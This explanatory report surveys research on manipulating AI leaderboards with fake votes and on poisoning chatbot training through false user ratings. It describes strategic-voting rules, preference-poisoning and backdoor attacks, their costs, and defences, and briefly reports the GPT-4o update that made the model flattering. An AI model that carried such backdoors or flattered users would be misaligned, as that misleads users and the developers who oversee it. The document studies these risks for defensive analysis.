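Fleisig and colleagues used a smaller dataset, with 55 models and just over 100,000 votes, and allowed an operator up to 10,000 strategic votes on randomly chosen pairs. Every model below second place could rise at least one place, 23 could rise more than ten, and the largest rise was 20. Fewer than 2,000 strategic votes were enough to move many models two or three places.

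The operator can choose votes without elaborate calculations. Min and colleagues' method recalculates the scores for each possible vote, but Fleisig and colleagues also tested a fixed rule, under which the operator votes for the target when it appears and otherwise for the weaker model. The largest rise was smaller under this rule, at 15 places, but the rule brought 15 models into the top five, compared with eight under the slower method. It works because a strong competitor's score drops sharply when it unexpectedly loses to a weaker model.

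Careless voters can also distort a ranking. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) found that models can shift by up to five places when 10% of votes are of poor quality, whether the voters are malicious or indifferent. In one of their tests, described by Huang, Shen and colleagues, replacing a tenth of the votes with random ones moved two models by as much as five places. An operator who chooses her votes can evidently have more effect with the same share, although Zhao and colleagues looked at only a few models.

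Fleisig and colleagues found that strategic voting worked best for models just below a cluster of others with slightly higher scores, where one small gain can carry a model past several competitors. Models in second to fourth place were harder to move, partly because they had been compared more often.

An operator may not need to cast dishonest votes. If her model is unusually good at some kind of question, she can ask only that kind and vote for whichever answer is really better. In the simulations, one model rose from 33rd place to 18th through added votes on questions in Hungarian. As few as 500 such votes were enough to change some models' ranks. The operator doesn't have to identify any models, and each vote would look reasonable to someone who checked it. The false accounts distort the mix of questions, which makes a specialised strength look like a general one.

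Companies can also exploit the ranking formula by submitting models instead of votes, much as duplicate answers can distort a reward model. Adding ten copies of a well-chosen competitor raised some target models by up to 15 places. Combining the copies with selective questions produced the largest rise, 45 places in a ranking of 55 models.

### When two models are almost tied

Some rankings are so close that a handful of votes decides them. Huang, Shen and colleagues found that they had to remove only two of 57,477 Arena votes to change the top model. Both votes recorded losses by one version of GPT-4 to models ranked 43rd and 45th, and removing them lifted it above another version that had been first. Unexpected results like these change a model's score the most.

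To find such votes without trying every combination, they estimated each vote's effect on the gap between two models, removed the votes with the largest effects and recalculated the ranking. Recalculating confirmed every change they report, but the method can miss others. Removing 28 of 29,845 votes was also enough to change the leader of a ranking based on questions about images, and removing 18 of 10,501 was enough for one on web design.

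The ranking from MT-bench, a test with 80 carefully written questions and expert judges, was harder to change. The researchers had to remove 92 of its 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. They suggest the questions and judges may explain the difference, though MT-bench also compared only six models.

No operator took part in any of this. The finding concerns how little separates the leading models, and it would hold if every vote were honest. It also doesn't tell an operator how to win, since she cannot delete other people's votes. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, looked at other kinds of change as well. On the same 57,477 votes, they could change the leader by reversing 3 votes, removing 5 or adding 9. (Their 5 is higher than the earlier 2 because neither search is sure to find the smallest possible set.)

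Of these options, an ordinary visitor can only add votes, and changing the leader that way was often much harder than doing so by removing votes. On the image and web-design rankings, the researchers found no set of added votes, up to 5% of the total, that changed the leader. Even the figure of nine assumes that the operator can choose which models are compared, but Arena makes that choice.

Margins of error also protect against false votes, though not for readers who look only at which model is first. Oyarhoseini and colleagues repeated the test under a stricter standard, in which the lower model had to overtake the higher one by more than the uncertainty in both scores. At the boundary between 22nd and 23rd place, the number of added votes needed rose from 2 to 26. Across their datasets, the stricter standard required about 13 times as many vote changes on average.

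Their method can also guide an attack. In a test where candidate comparisons arrived one at a time, it moved models into or out of a chosen top group with about 74 changes on average, compared with 92 for Min and colleagues' method.

### From stored votes to the live ranking

The studies look more consistent if one compares interactions instead of votes, and measures them against the size of each dataset:

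| Study | Stored votes | Simulated move | Interactions | Share of stored votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | 1.7 million | About 10 places, from around 92nd | 20,000 | 1.2% |
| Fleisig and colleagues | 100,000 | 2 or 3 places | Under 2,000 | Under 2% |
| Huang, Nasr and colleagues | 1.7 million | 2nd to 1st | 45,000 | 2.6% |
| Fleisig and colleagues | 100,000 | Up to 20 places | Up to 10,000 | Up to 10% |
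| Huang, Nasr and colleagues | 1.7 million | 5th to 1st | 206,000 | 12% |
| Cho and Kim | 140,000 | 5th to 1st | 22,200 | 16% |

The percentages are only a rough guide because the rows differ in method and in how well the operator could identify the models. Small moves in rank generally took a few per cent of the data or less, while a climb from fifth place to first took more than a tenth.

Arena's live text ranking has over 5 million votes. Fleisig and colleagues varied the size of their dataset from a quarter to twice the original and found that the number of false votes needed for a given rise in the ranking grew roughly in proportion. If that holds, a rise that takes 2,000 votes in their data would take about 100,000 on the live text ranking, and one that takes 10,000 would take about 500,000. These estimates extrapolate to a ranking 25 times larger than any they tested. Arena's separate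 rankings for coding and search are closer in size to their dataset, so the original figures may apply better there.

A new model may also be easier to move on the text ranking than the ranking's 5 million votes suggest, because it starts with few votes of its own and Arena shows it more often than other models. The ranking probably brings a model the most publicity in its first weeks.

The simulations leave out much of what an attacker would face on the live site. Arena limits votes, looks for bots and suspicious voting patterns, and can respond once it notices something wrong. Cho and Kim therefore present their interaction counts as evidence of relative risk, not as the exact number an attack would need.

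These figures are also for votes and interactions, not accounts. Without limits, a single account could produce all of them. Suppose an operator wants each account to stop after three comparisons, about as many votes as early Arena visitors cast on average. The 45,000 interactions needed to move a model from second to first would then take 15,000 accounts, most of which would never vote. An operator who casts 2,000 votes, one in every comparison, would need 667 accounts, and each would look like a visitor who voted three times and left.

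## Can false ratings change what a trained model says?

In experiments on small open models, a few hundred poisoned ratings changed which of two statements a model picked and how secure its code was. The ratings had almost no effect on its answers to open-ended questions about invented facts. None of these experiments used live ratings from a commercial chatbot, where honest users may supply millions of ratings and the developer may filter them before training.

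### How ratings reached GPT-4o

OpenAI used several weighted reward signals to train the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model more flattering. One signal came from user ratings, and others measured qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness. OpenAI believes that the ratings and the update's other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

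The company had no test before release that specifically tracked flattery, but it recognised the problem within two days of completing the release, presumably because the flattery appeared in conversations on many subjects. A false claim about one obscure product would be much harder to spot.

In an earlier post about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Some developers use ratings less directly in training. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production chatbot whose developers built models to predict when users would click thumbs-up. They used these predictions as one of several scores for ranking candidate answers, but not as a direct reward, partly because users often click at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common. False ratings could still affect that ranking,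 but the other scores would limit their influence.

### The dilution argument

Hillel and colleagues list several reasons why many people regard training on user feedback as low-risk. One dishonest user seems able to do little harm, because 200 poisoned ratings in a million make up only 0.02% of the total, and the honest ones should outweigh them. Preference tuning also supposedly changes a model's style more than its knowledge, and users can only rate the model's answers, not write them.

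The dilution argument works fairly well for a leaderboard, where every vote affects the same few scores, so an operator needs more false votes as the total grows. But people rate a chatbot's answers on many subjects. Suppose 20 people have rated answers about which of two little-known programs to install, and all preferred program A. If an operator adds 200 ratings in favour of program B, B has 91% of the ratings on that question, no matter how many users have rated answers about recipes or poems.

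A language model doesn't learn each question separately, so ratings on other subjects may have some effect. But the number of honest ratings on the same subject may matter much more than the total.

### Planting a claim with upvotes

Hillel and colleagues tested what a user with no special access could do. The user chooses the prompts and rates the answers, but the model writes them, so she has to get it to produce a false statement before she can reward it. She writes prompts that lead the model to make the false statement in some answers and an ordinary one in others, then upvotes the false answers.

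The attacker can upvote the false statement only if the model sometimes makes it, but her ratings would teach the model little if it always did, because training could hardly make the statement more likely. In trials, the attacker's prompts produced the false statement in 43% of GPT-5's answers, and in 47% and 68% of answers from two smaller open models.

Hillel and colleagues simulated the ratings for their main experiments. They combined 200 poisoned examples with 1,800 from a public preference dataset and used them to tune Zephyr-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters. Most runs used KTO, which learns from individual upvotes and downvotes. One run used DPO (direct preference optimization), which learns from comparisons between pairs of answers without a separate reward model.

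The experiments used three kinds of target: claims about invented animals, false financial news, and code that skips a security check when it connects to a website. In the first test, the model had to choose between a poisoned answer and a sound one. The second test measured how often the model's answer to an open question contained the false claim or the insecure code.

| Target, with 200 of 2,000 ratings poisoned | Choice between two answers | Open answers |
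|---|---|---|
| Invented animals | 51% to 65% (5% before) | No clear effect |
| False financial news | 81% (34% before) | No clear effect |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |
| Invented animals, trained with DPO | 11% | 5% |

The first row gives a range because the prompts were worded in two ways. The tuned models scored about the same as before on a short test of general knowledge and reasoning, so a developer who checked only for a loss of ability would probably have missed the change.

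Hillel and colleagues also gave the attacker direct control of the training examples, including the text of the answers. With the same number of poisoned examples, the model chose the false claim 97% of the time and repeated it in 93% of open answers. Preference tuning can evidently change what a model states as fact, but an ordinary user has difficulty doing this mainly because she can't write the answers herself.

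### Where the attack barely worked

The two-answer test makes the attack look stronger than it would seem to someone using the chatbot. A model picking at random would choose the false claim half the time, so a score of 51% means the model no longer rejected the claim but did not yet favour it. People also rarely ask a chatbot to choose between two prepared statements.

On open questions about the animals and the financial news, the model went back to its original answers in datasets of up to 5,000 ratings, even when 40% were poisoned. False claims appeared only in a preliminary run with 10,000 ratings, half of them poisoned, where they showed up in 16% of answers. Hillel and colleagues expect even more poisoned ratings to have a larger effect, but one preliminary result is weak evidence for that.

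Insecure code was easier to promote than an invented animal, probably because the model could already write it. The ratings only had to make an existing behavior more common, whereas the invented animal contradicted the model's earlier training. If this explanation is right, an operator would have a better chance of changing which of two real products a chatbot recommends than of getting it to describe a fictional one as real.

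Hillel and colleagues call the DPO results comparable to those from KTO, but 11% is only about a fifth of even the lower KTO figure. DPO itself may not be the obstacle, though. In *DPOison-VL* (2026), an attack poisoned 8% of the preference pairs for a small model that handles both images and text. On two of the three tasks, the attack was strong by the second round of DPO training and remained stable through the fifth.

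The simulations also left out any safeguards that commercial developers may have, which Hillel and colleagues acknowledge they could not test. They also acknowledge that other subjects or training methods might give different results. They contacted major developers about the weakness.

### What earlier attackers could control

Earlier research on poisoned preference data usually assumed the attacker had more access than this attack requires. Hillel and colleagues say that *Best-of-Venom* and *PoisonBench*, both from 2024, assume the attacker controls the user's prompt and the model's answer. They place *RLHFPoison* (2023) among work that mostly changed a model's style or planted specific triggers, and say that such attacks generally need privileged access to the training process.

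*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) describes a hypothetical attack by a hired annotator who writes prompts and labels the model's answers. The annotator adds a secret word to some harmful requests and marks the more harmful answer as better. This is meant to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger, in this case the secret word. Anyone who knows the word could then get the trained model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse.

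Poisoning only 0.5% of the data, or 212 examples, cut the reward model's accuracy at preferring the safer answer from about 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. But the backdoor usually didn't reach the finished chatbot until about 5% of the data was poisoned. In the second stage of training, the reward model rates new answers written by the chatbot, so the annotator can no longer choose or label them. With only a few triggered prompts, the chatbot has few chances to produce a harmful answer and be rewarded for it.

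An attacker may also bypass feedback channels by publishing a poisoned dataset. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) showed that such a dataset could plant a backdoor in a model while improving its test scores, which gives developers a reason to use the dataset. With 2% to 10% of the examples poisoned, the backdoor worked in at least 82% of trials in every configuration tested. This attack needs no false accounts, but the developer has to accept a whole dataset from someone it doesn't control.

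### A fixed number or a fixed share

Honest ratings protect a large service by dilution only if the operator of the fake accounts needs a fixed share of all ratings, because she must then submit more false ratings as honest ones increase. If a fixed number is enough, a service with a hundred times as many ratings is no safer.

Hillel and colleagues found that the number of poisoned ratings mattered more than their share of the total. When they mixed 100 poisoned ratings about financial news with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false story 73% of the time. They suggest that the poisoned ratings all push the model in the same direction, while ratings on other subjects mostly push in unrelated directions and so don't cancel out the poisoned ones. But the poisoned ratings were still about 1% of that mixture. In a pool of a million, 100 would be 0.01%, a far smaller share than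 any they tested.

Attacks on other stages of training have succeeded with much smaller shares of poisoned data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the phrase, but with 100 the attack failed. The largest model had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training text.

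Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they tuned an existing model on example conversations. Some taught it to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

These results don't transfer directly to ratings, because the attacker in this study writes complete training examples, which is more than a chatbot user can do. The researchers did not test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training would survive the later stages that turn a model into a chatbot. In one experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, says the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviour.

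Rando and Tramèr concluded that the share of poisoned examples matters more than their number. When 3% of the data was poisoned, training on it twice made the backdoor work, but less well than training once on data that was 5% poisoned. This is fairly weak evidence against the idea that a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough, because repeating examples is different from adding new ones, and Rando and Tramèr did not vary the amount of clean data separately.

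A theoretical result helps to explain when each pattern might apply. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, analysed DPO for a simplified class of models. Let *v* be the difference between the numerical features of the preferred answer and those of the rejected one, *p* the probability that the model currently assigns to the recorded preference, and β a training setting. An honest label pushes the model's parameters by β(1 − *p*)*v*. If someone reverses the label, the push becomes −β*pv*. The change is

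$$-\beta p\,v - \beta(1-p)\,v = -\beta v.$$

The probability *p* cancels out, so a reversed label has the same effect at every point in training. To bring the model to a target behaviour, the operator's labels must together cancel the pull that honest data would exert there. If that pull has strength *G*, she needs at least *G*/(2β) reversed labels, and possibly more, because the available pairs don't necessarily push in the right direction.

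Honest ratings on the same subject add to *G* as they accumulate, but those on unrelated subjects should add little, because moving towards the target hardly changes how well the model fits them. On this reading, the number of false ratings an operator needs to target a rare subject barely depends on the size of the service, while an operator who wants to change the chatbot's general tone has to compete with honest ratings from almost every user. Yang and colleagues also describe a result by Nika and colleagues (2025), who found that the number of added pairs needed to mislead preference tuning grows in proportion to the original dataset. That fits the case of changing the general tone better than the case of targeting a rare subject.

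### What extra accounts add

A single account could in principle supply all 200 poisoned ratings. Extra accounts become useful when a developer limits how much each account can contribute. If each may contribute five ratings, 200 poisoned ratings need 40 accounts. The same cap leads to very different numbers for other attacks:

| Attack | Poisoned ratings | Accounts needed |
|---|---|---|
| False financial news, two-answer test | 100 | 20 |
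| Invented animals, two-answer test | 200 | 40 |
| False claims in 16% of open answers | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| A 5% share of one million ratings | 50,000 | 10,000 |

The first three rows use the numbers of poisoned ratings from the experiments by Hillel and colleagues and assume that the same numbers would be enough on a larger service. The last row applies the 5% share from Rando and Tramèr to an imaginary pool of a million ratings. If a fixed number of ratings is enough, a cap of five ratings is a minor inconvenience for an operator who wants to influence a narrow choice, but if she needs a fixed share, she has to run thousands of accounts under the same cap.

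The attacker would also need more conversations than ratings, because only some answers contain the false statement. At the rates found in the trials, collecting 200 upvotes would take about 290 to 470 answers. With 40 accounts, each would need 7 to 12 answers, which an ordinary user could easily request in a day.

The operator of the fake accounts might also have to keep them active. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the model's first year, each with new training. If a developer uses only recent ratings for each update, the effect of old false ratings may fade, and the operator would have to supply new ones. If the developer keeps old ratings in the training data, a single campaign could affect several updates.

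An attack on paid annotation needs far fewer accounts. An attacker with two places on the small InstructGPT team could have supplied 5% of the labels, the share at which Rando and Tramèr's backdoor reached the finished chatbot. The attacker would have had to poison nearly all of those labels, though, and Rando and Tramèr assumed that nobody checked the labels for sabotage.

### Training that limits each rating's effect

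A developer can try to reduce the damage without finding out which ratings are false. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) bases its defences on the fixed effect of reversing a label. The size of that effect depends only on how much the two answers differ, so a developer can calculate it for every pair before training. The first method discards the *K* pairs whose reversal would have the largest effect, where *K* is the largest number of reversed labels the developer expects. A second keeps all the pairs but gives the most influential ones less weight.

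Suppose a dataset has 2,000 pairs, and the developer expects at most 200 reversed labels. Reversing the label on one of the 200 most influential pairs changes the total push by 1 unit on average, while reversing any other label changes it by at most 0.5. Without a defence, an operator who reverses those 200 labels could shift the average push by up to 200/2,000, or 0.1. If the developer discards those pairs, the operator can still reverse 200 of the remaining 1,800 labels, but this shifts the average by at most 100/1,800, or about 0.056.

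But discarding 200 pairs also removes honest information, which can also shift the model. In this example, the paper's general formula allows for a further shift of up to 0.15, more than the undefended attack could cause. The actual shift may be much smaller if the discarded pairs resemble the rest. The method therefore helps most when an operator concentrates on influential pairs and the developer can do without them. This agrees with what Yang and colleagues found on three public datasets. Their guarantees cover only the simplified models, though they also ran preliminary tests on small models of a more complex kind.

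The defence also assumes that the attacker only changes labels on comparisons already in the dataset, but an attacker who uses the chatbot can create new comparisons with her prompts. The guarantee depends on the developer choosing *K* correctly, too. With a cap of five ratings per account, a *K* of 200 allows for 40 false accounts. An attacker with 400 accounts can supply 2,000 poisoned ratings, and the guarantee no longer applies.

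*Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports a similar limit among simulated hospitals that train a model together. Three methods designed to withstand bad contributions all failed once false participants made up half the group.

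## What do extra accounts cost, and where have they been used?

Phone verifications for 450 accounts cost about $117 at average US prices. Reporters have found a busy trade in accounts on platforms that pay people to train AI models. The buyers mostly seem to want the wages, and nobody appears to have shown publicly that false accounts changed a model's behaviour or its place on a leaderboard.

### Adding up the cost of an attack

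To price an attack on a leaderboard, Huang, Nasr and colleagues add three costs in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*:

$$\text{cost} = \left\lceil \frac{N}{m} \right\rceil c_{\text{account}} + N\,c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{detector}}$$

*N* is the number of actions (comparisons requested or votes cast), and *m* is the most actions one account can take. The half-brackets mean rounding up to a whole number of accounts. The first term is the number of accounts times the price of one. The second covers whatever the operator pays per action, such as a fee for solving a puzzle meant to stop bots. The third is the one-off cost of building a program that recognises the target model from its answers.

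Huang, Nasr and colleagues put that one-off cost at 440 dollars at most. They assume the operator collects 50 answers to each question from each of 30 models. Each set of 50 answers costs about 13 cents for the ten commercial models and 5 cents for the 20 open ones, or about 2.20 dollars per question, and they used 200 questions. If the site had no defences, a single account could do everything else almost for free, so the whole attack would cost about 440 dollars. Arena has always had some defences, so this was never the actual cost of attacking it.

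Suppose the site lets each account request 100 comparisons. The simulated move from second place to first took 45,000 comparisons, so the operator needs 450 accounts. The accounts cost 117 dollars at 26 cents each, the average price of a phone verification in the United States. Adding the detector brings the total to 557 dollars, if there is no charge per action.

A limit of 100 is generous, since the 1.7 million votes in the simulation came from about 477,000 users, an average of 3.5 each. Huang, Nasr and colleagues suggest basing the limit on how much honest people use the site, such as the median user's activity, although that would cut off many visitors who wanted to continue. At three comparisons per account, an attacker would need 15,000 accounts, which would cost 3,900 dollars.

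Adding a cost to each action can be more effective. If the site required a puzzle for every comparison and a solving service charged a fifth of a cent per puzzle (an assumed price), 45,000 comparisons would cost only 90 dollars more. The site could also reject or discount votes on questions it has seen before. An operator whose detector works question by question would then need new sample answers for every comparison. At 2.20 dollars a question, 45,000 comparisons would cost her 99,000 dollars, including the original 440 dollars for the first 200 questions.

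The 99,000 dollar figure depends heavily on the kind of detector, though. An operator whose detector doesn't need to see the question, such as Cho and Kim's InterPol, doesn't have to collect new samples each time. Neither does a company promoting its own model, which can check its own records or hide a recognisable pattern in the model's text. For these operators, the rule mainly means producing 45,000 different questions, which a language model can do cheaply.

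### What a phone verification costs

The 26 cents comes from the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI), which tracks the market for false phone verifications. Many sites send new users a code by text message to confirm that a person with a phone is signing up. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* explains that vendors receive these codes on "farms" of thousands of SIM cards and virtual phone numbers, then sell them to people who want to open accounts in bulk.

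*Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), the paper in *Science* behind the index, covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. The researchers found 17 vendors and calculate prices from a few of the largest. Average prices varied widely by country:

| Country of the phone number | Average price, July 2024 to July 2025 | 450 accounts | 15,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | $0.08 | $36 | $1,200 |
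| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $45 | $1,500 |
| United States | $0.26 | $117 | $3,900 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $1,458 | $48,600 |
| Japan | $4.93 | $2,219 | $73,950 |

COTSI's *Methodology* gives a typical price of around 50 cents, while The Jerusalem Post reports that most numbers cost less than 30 cents. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-wrote the paper, told the newspaper that the costs were "absolutely trivial". His description seems fair for a company promoting a product, even one that needs 15,000 accounts, unless it has to use Japanese or Australian numbers.

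The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo ID. The most reliable verifications use physical SIM cards, so vendors have to pass on the cost of the cards. But high prices in one country protect a feedback channel only if it requires numbers from that country. A consultation open only to people with Japanese phone numbers would benefit from Japan's rules, whereas an operator attacking a worldwide leaderboard can buy British numbers instead.

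Prices also differ by platform. The average was 8 cents for Meta, 10 cents for X and 12 cents for Amazon, but 89 cents for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. People on Telegram and WhatsApp can see which country a number comes from, so an operator who wants to pass for a local has to buy local numbers. The researchers found that average prices rose by 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp in the month before national elections. They found no such link for Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered in one country can easily post about another.

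Fake accounts on an AI leaderboard would probably be among the cheaper ones to verify. One SIM card can verify accounts on hundreds of platforms, and vendors recover its cost by selling codes for the most popular ones, such as Facebook and Telegram. Revenue from the other platforms' codes is mostly profit, so vendors can sell them for little.

Governments can restrict the supply of phone numbers. In April 2025, the United Kingdom became the first European country to pass a law against SIM farms. Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, and by September 2025 vendors had stopped offering Russian numbers. But vendors based in Russia kept selling numbers from other countries.

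### What the price leaves out

A code does not always produce a working account. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and over 90% with another. At 21%, an operator would need about 2,140 attempts to get 450 accounts. Much of the difference came from virtual numbers, which many platforms now block. These numbers often carry information showing that they belong to a business service. A platform may also ban the internet address behind a failed attempt, so the operator may have to pay for new addresses.

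The account she gets is new and empty, so a site may treat it with suspicion. If the site asks visitors to log in through an established social media profile, she can buy one in a separate market. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) counted 38,253 accounts advertised on 11 marketplaces over about five months. The accounts were for X, Instagram, Facebook, TikTok and YouTube. These platforms forbid selling accounts, but doing so is not inherently illegal.

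Some feedback channels don't ask for a phone number. COTSI lists OpenAI among the services for which vendors sell verifications, but according to OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?*, new users no longer need one to open an account or use ChatGPT. They need one only to create their first API key, which lets a program use OpenAI's models. An operator who wants to rate ChatGPT's answers can therefore open accounts without paying for verification. Even at 50 cents per verification, the 40 accounts that could supply 200 poisoned ratings, at five ratings per account, would cost 20 dollars.

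### How AI agents reduce the labour

The cost formula leaves out the operator's time, which could easily cost more than the accounts. At one minute each, the 45,000 comparisons would take a person 750 hours. At 5 dollars an hour, that would cost 3,750 dollars, or 32 times the price of 450 US phone verifications.

For simple votes, an operator could have automated most of this work years ago with an ordinary script. Writing was harder to automate convincingly, though never very expensive. COTSI cites a NATO research centre's finding that ten euros bought 200 comments, 10,000 likes or 90,000 views on social media. Those comments may have looked crude, but language models can now write a different, suitable one for each account. The University of Cambridge mentions a network of 1,140 accounts on X that used generative AI to hold automated conversations.

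Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI agent that completes surveys on its own for about 5 cents each. A human participant typically earns about $1.50 per survey. He described the agent in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, published in *PNAS* in 2025. If an operator spread 45,000 comparisons over 15,000 accounts, and each account's three comparisons took about as much work as one survey, human labour would cost $22,500 and the agent $750.

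The agent still needs 15,000 accounts. AI makes it cheaper to run an account but doesn't directly make a phone number cheaper. As labour gets cheaper, the price of accounts and the limit on each one determine more of the total cost.

Huang, Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that a wealthy attacker could also hire many users to submit votes that no filter would recognise, and they consider this almost impossible to prevent. The cost of doing this depends more on wages than on the price of accounts.

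### The trade in annotators' accounts

The recorded cases closest to AI training come from the platforms that hire annotators. One of the best known, Outlier, belongs to Scale AI, which prepares training data for large technology companies. Outlier pays workers around the world according to where they live, so an account registered in Europe or the United States is worth far more to a worker in Kenya than one registered at home.

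AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes how people sell and rent such accounts on Facebook and WhatsApp. A buyer may take over an account completely, or the owner may keep it, hire a "tasker" to do the work, and split the pay. The tasker hides his location with a residential proxy, which makes his internet traffic appear to come from a private home in the owner's country. Outlier blocks ordinary location-hiding services, whose addresses are well known, but a home internet address is harder to recognise.

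The reporters Michael Bird and Nathan Schepers tested the market under false names. In a WhatsApp group of about 1,000 members, a man with a Kenyan phone number offered to open an Outlier account using a reporter's Spanish number and identity document. When he began the registration, the reporter received the confirmation text. The experiment stopped when Outlier asked for photo ID. The man said he obtained ten ready-to-work false accounts a day, but the reporters had no other evidence of this.

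The reporters also tried to buy an account. The seller asked for 70 dollars, then another 30 for an extra program, then another 50. They paid 100 dollars and never received the account, so neither 70 nor 100 dollars is a reliable price. An Indian account was on offer for only 25 dollars because it would earn so little.

When the reporters advertised for taskers and offered 40% of an account's earnings, six people in Kenya replied. One said the Canadian owner of the account he was using gave him 50%. Another supplied images showing that he had worked on an Italian account through an Italian proxy.

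Most of this trade doesn't fit the definition of a Sybil attack. A Kenyan who does all the work on one Canadian account is still counted as one person. The developer is wrong about where he lives and perhaps about what he knows, which matters if the developer wanted Canadian opinions.

One of the six said he managed a team of taskers and that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. If that is true, he had as many accounts as OpenAI had contractors for InstructGPT. Different people may have worked on each account and given their own honest ratings. But he could have told them all how to rate, in which case a developer would have seen 40 annotators who agreed with one another.

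Outlier didn't tell AlgorithmWatch whether it can be sure that the people who sign up are the ones doing the work. It said that every contributor must pass an identity check and that it monitors behaviour and closes suspicious accounts. The blocked accounts suggest these checks catch some operators.

Business Insider's *AI training is booming* found the same trade on a larger scale, with at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real and fake accounts. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the reporters contacted it. Internal documents showed that Scale AI had been fighting fraudulent and duplicate accounts for years and had barred people in some countries from certain projects. These documents are stronger evidence than the sellers' claims because they show that the company found duplicates.

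According to Futurism, records obtained by the magazine *Inc.* show that contributors to a Scale AI project for Google submitted gibberish, false information and text from ChatGPT-like models between March 2023 and April 2024, and many still got paid. The project was meant to employ experts. *AI Management* (2025), a blog post about the report, quotes a former contributor who said the project had "no authentication at the beginning". It also quotes Scale AI's reply that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company removed spam before anything reached customers.

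None of these reports shows that a trained model changed. The people involved wanted to keep earning money, so they had a reason to give the ratings the platform expected. Someone with a political or commercial aim could buy accounts from the same sellers, but no published case shows anyone doing so.

Identity checks haven't prevented a similar trade in LinkedIn profiles. Indicator's *ID-Verified Hot Chicks* describes companies that rent profiles from people whose identity documents LinkedIn has verified, then use the profiles to send sales messages. Renting can also be a problem for personhood credentials.

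### Automated answers in paid studies

Researchers who pay people to answer questions online face much the same problem as AI developers, and have studied it for longer. Kennedy, Clifford and colleagues (2020), in *The shape of and solutions to the MTurk quality crisis*, looked at 38 studies run on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay. They found that some participants used remote servers to hide their locations, and that this had become more common. These participants gave especially poor answers, which could make an experiment's effects look weaker than they were. The fraud could therefore change a study's results even when nobody was trying to influence them.

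Real participants who are paid for their judgement may also let a program answer for them. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) paid Mechanical Turk workers to summarise research abstracts. The researchers estimated from the workers' keystrokes and writing style that 33% to 46% of them had used a language model. The test was small and covered one task that suits language models well, so the share could be quite different for workers who compare two answers.

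Westwood's agent needs no human participant. It takes on a persona with a given age, education and other characteristics, remembers its earlier answers and adjusts its writing to match. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, in which participants must follow a simple instruction to show that they are reading.

He also calculated that adding between 10 and 52 false responses from such agents to each of seven national polls from before the 2024 US presidential election would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead. At 5 cents each, 52 responses cost 2.60 dollars. So few were needed partly because the candidates were almost tied, like the leading models on Arena.

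Westwood showed that a single agent can pass as many different people once it gets into a survey, but not that anyone had done this to a real poll. An operator would also have to get the agent into a survey company's panel under many names, and some companies choose their participants instead of letting volunteers sign up.

### Leaderboards and AI consultations

In January 2025, Arena said it knew of no attacks on its ranking, and it doesn't appear to have confirmed any since, so the evidence for this threat still comes from simulations.

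The best-known dispute over gaming the ranking involved a customised model and no false accounts. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, tuned for conversation, which reached second place. The version Meta had released to the public ranked 32nd when Arena later tested it. Arena said that Meta should have made the difference clearer, and Arena changed its own rules. The votes were presumably honest, but the episode altered the ranking and shows that a high place was valuable enough for a large company to prepare a special model.

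There also seems to be no confirmed case of false accounts in a public consultation by an AI developer. Few such consultations have taken place, and most have had little direct effect on a product, so an operator of false accounts may have had little reason to target them. A government consultation on internet regulation better shows what can happen when companies care about the result.

### The net neutrality comments

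In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked for comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. It received more than 22 million. In 2021, the New York Attorney General reported that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

More than 8.5 million of the comments came from a repeal campaign funded by large broadband companies. The campaign hired marketing firms to find supporters, for instance by offering people gift cards or prize draw entries. Nearly all the firms instead made up the responses and attached the names and addresses of real people who never agreed to comment. The campaign spent $4.2 million on the comments, or about 49 cents each, which is close to COTSI's typical price for a phone verification.

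Another 7.7 million fake comments came from a 19-year-old college student who supported net neutrality. He used software to submit them under invented names, and apparently needed no budget or organisation. Most of the fake comments therefore came from him and an industry-funded operation on the opposite side.

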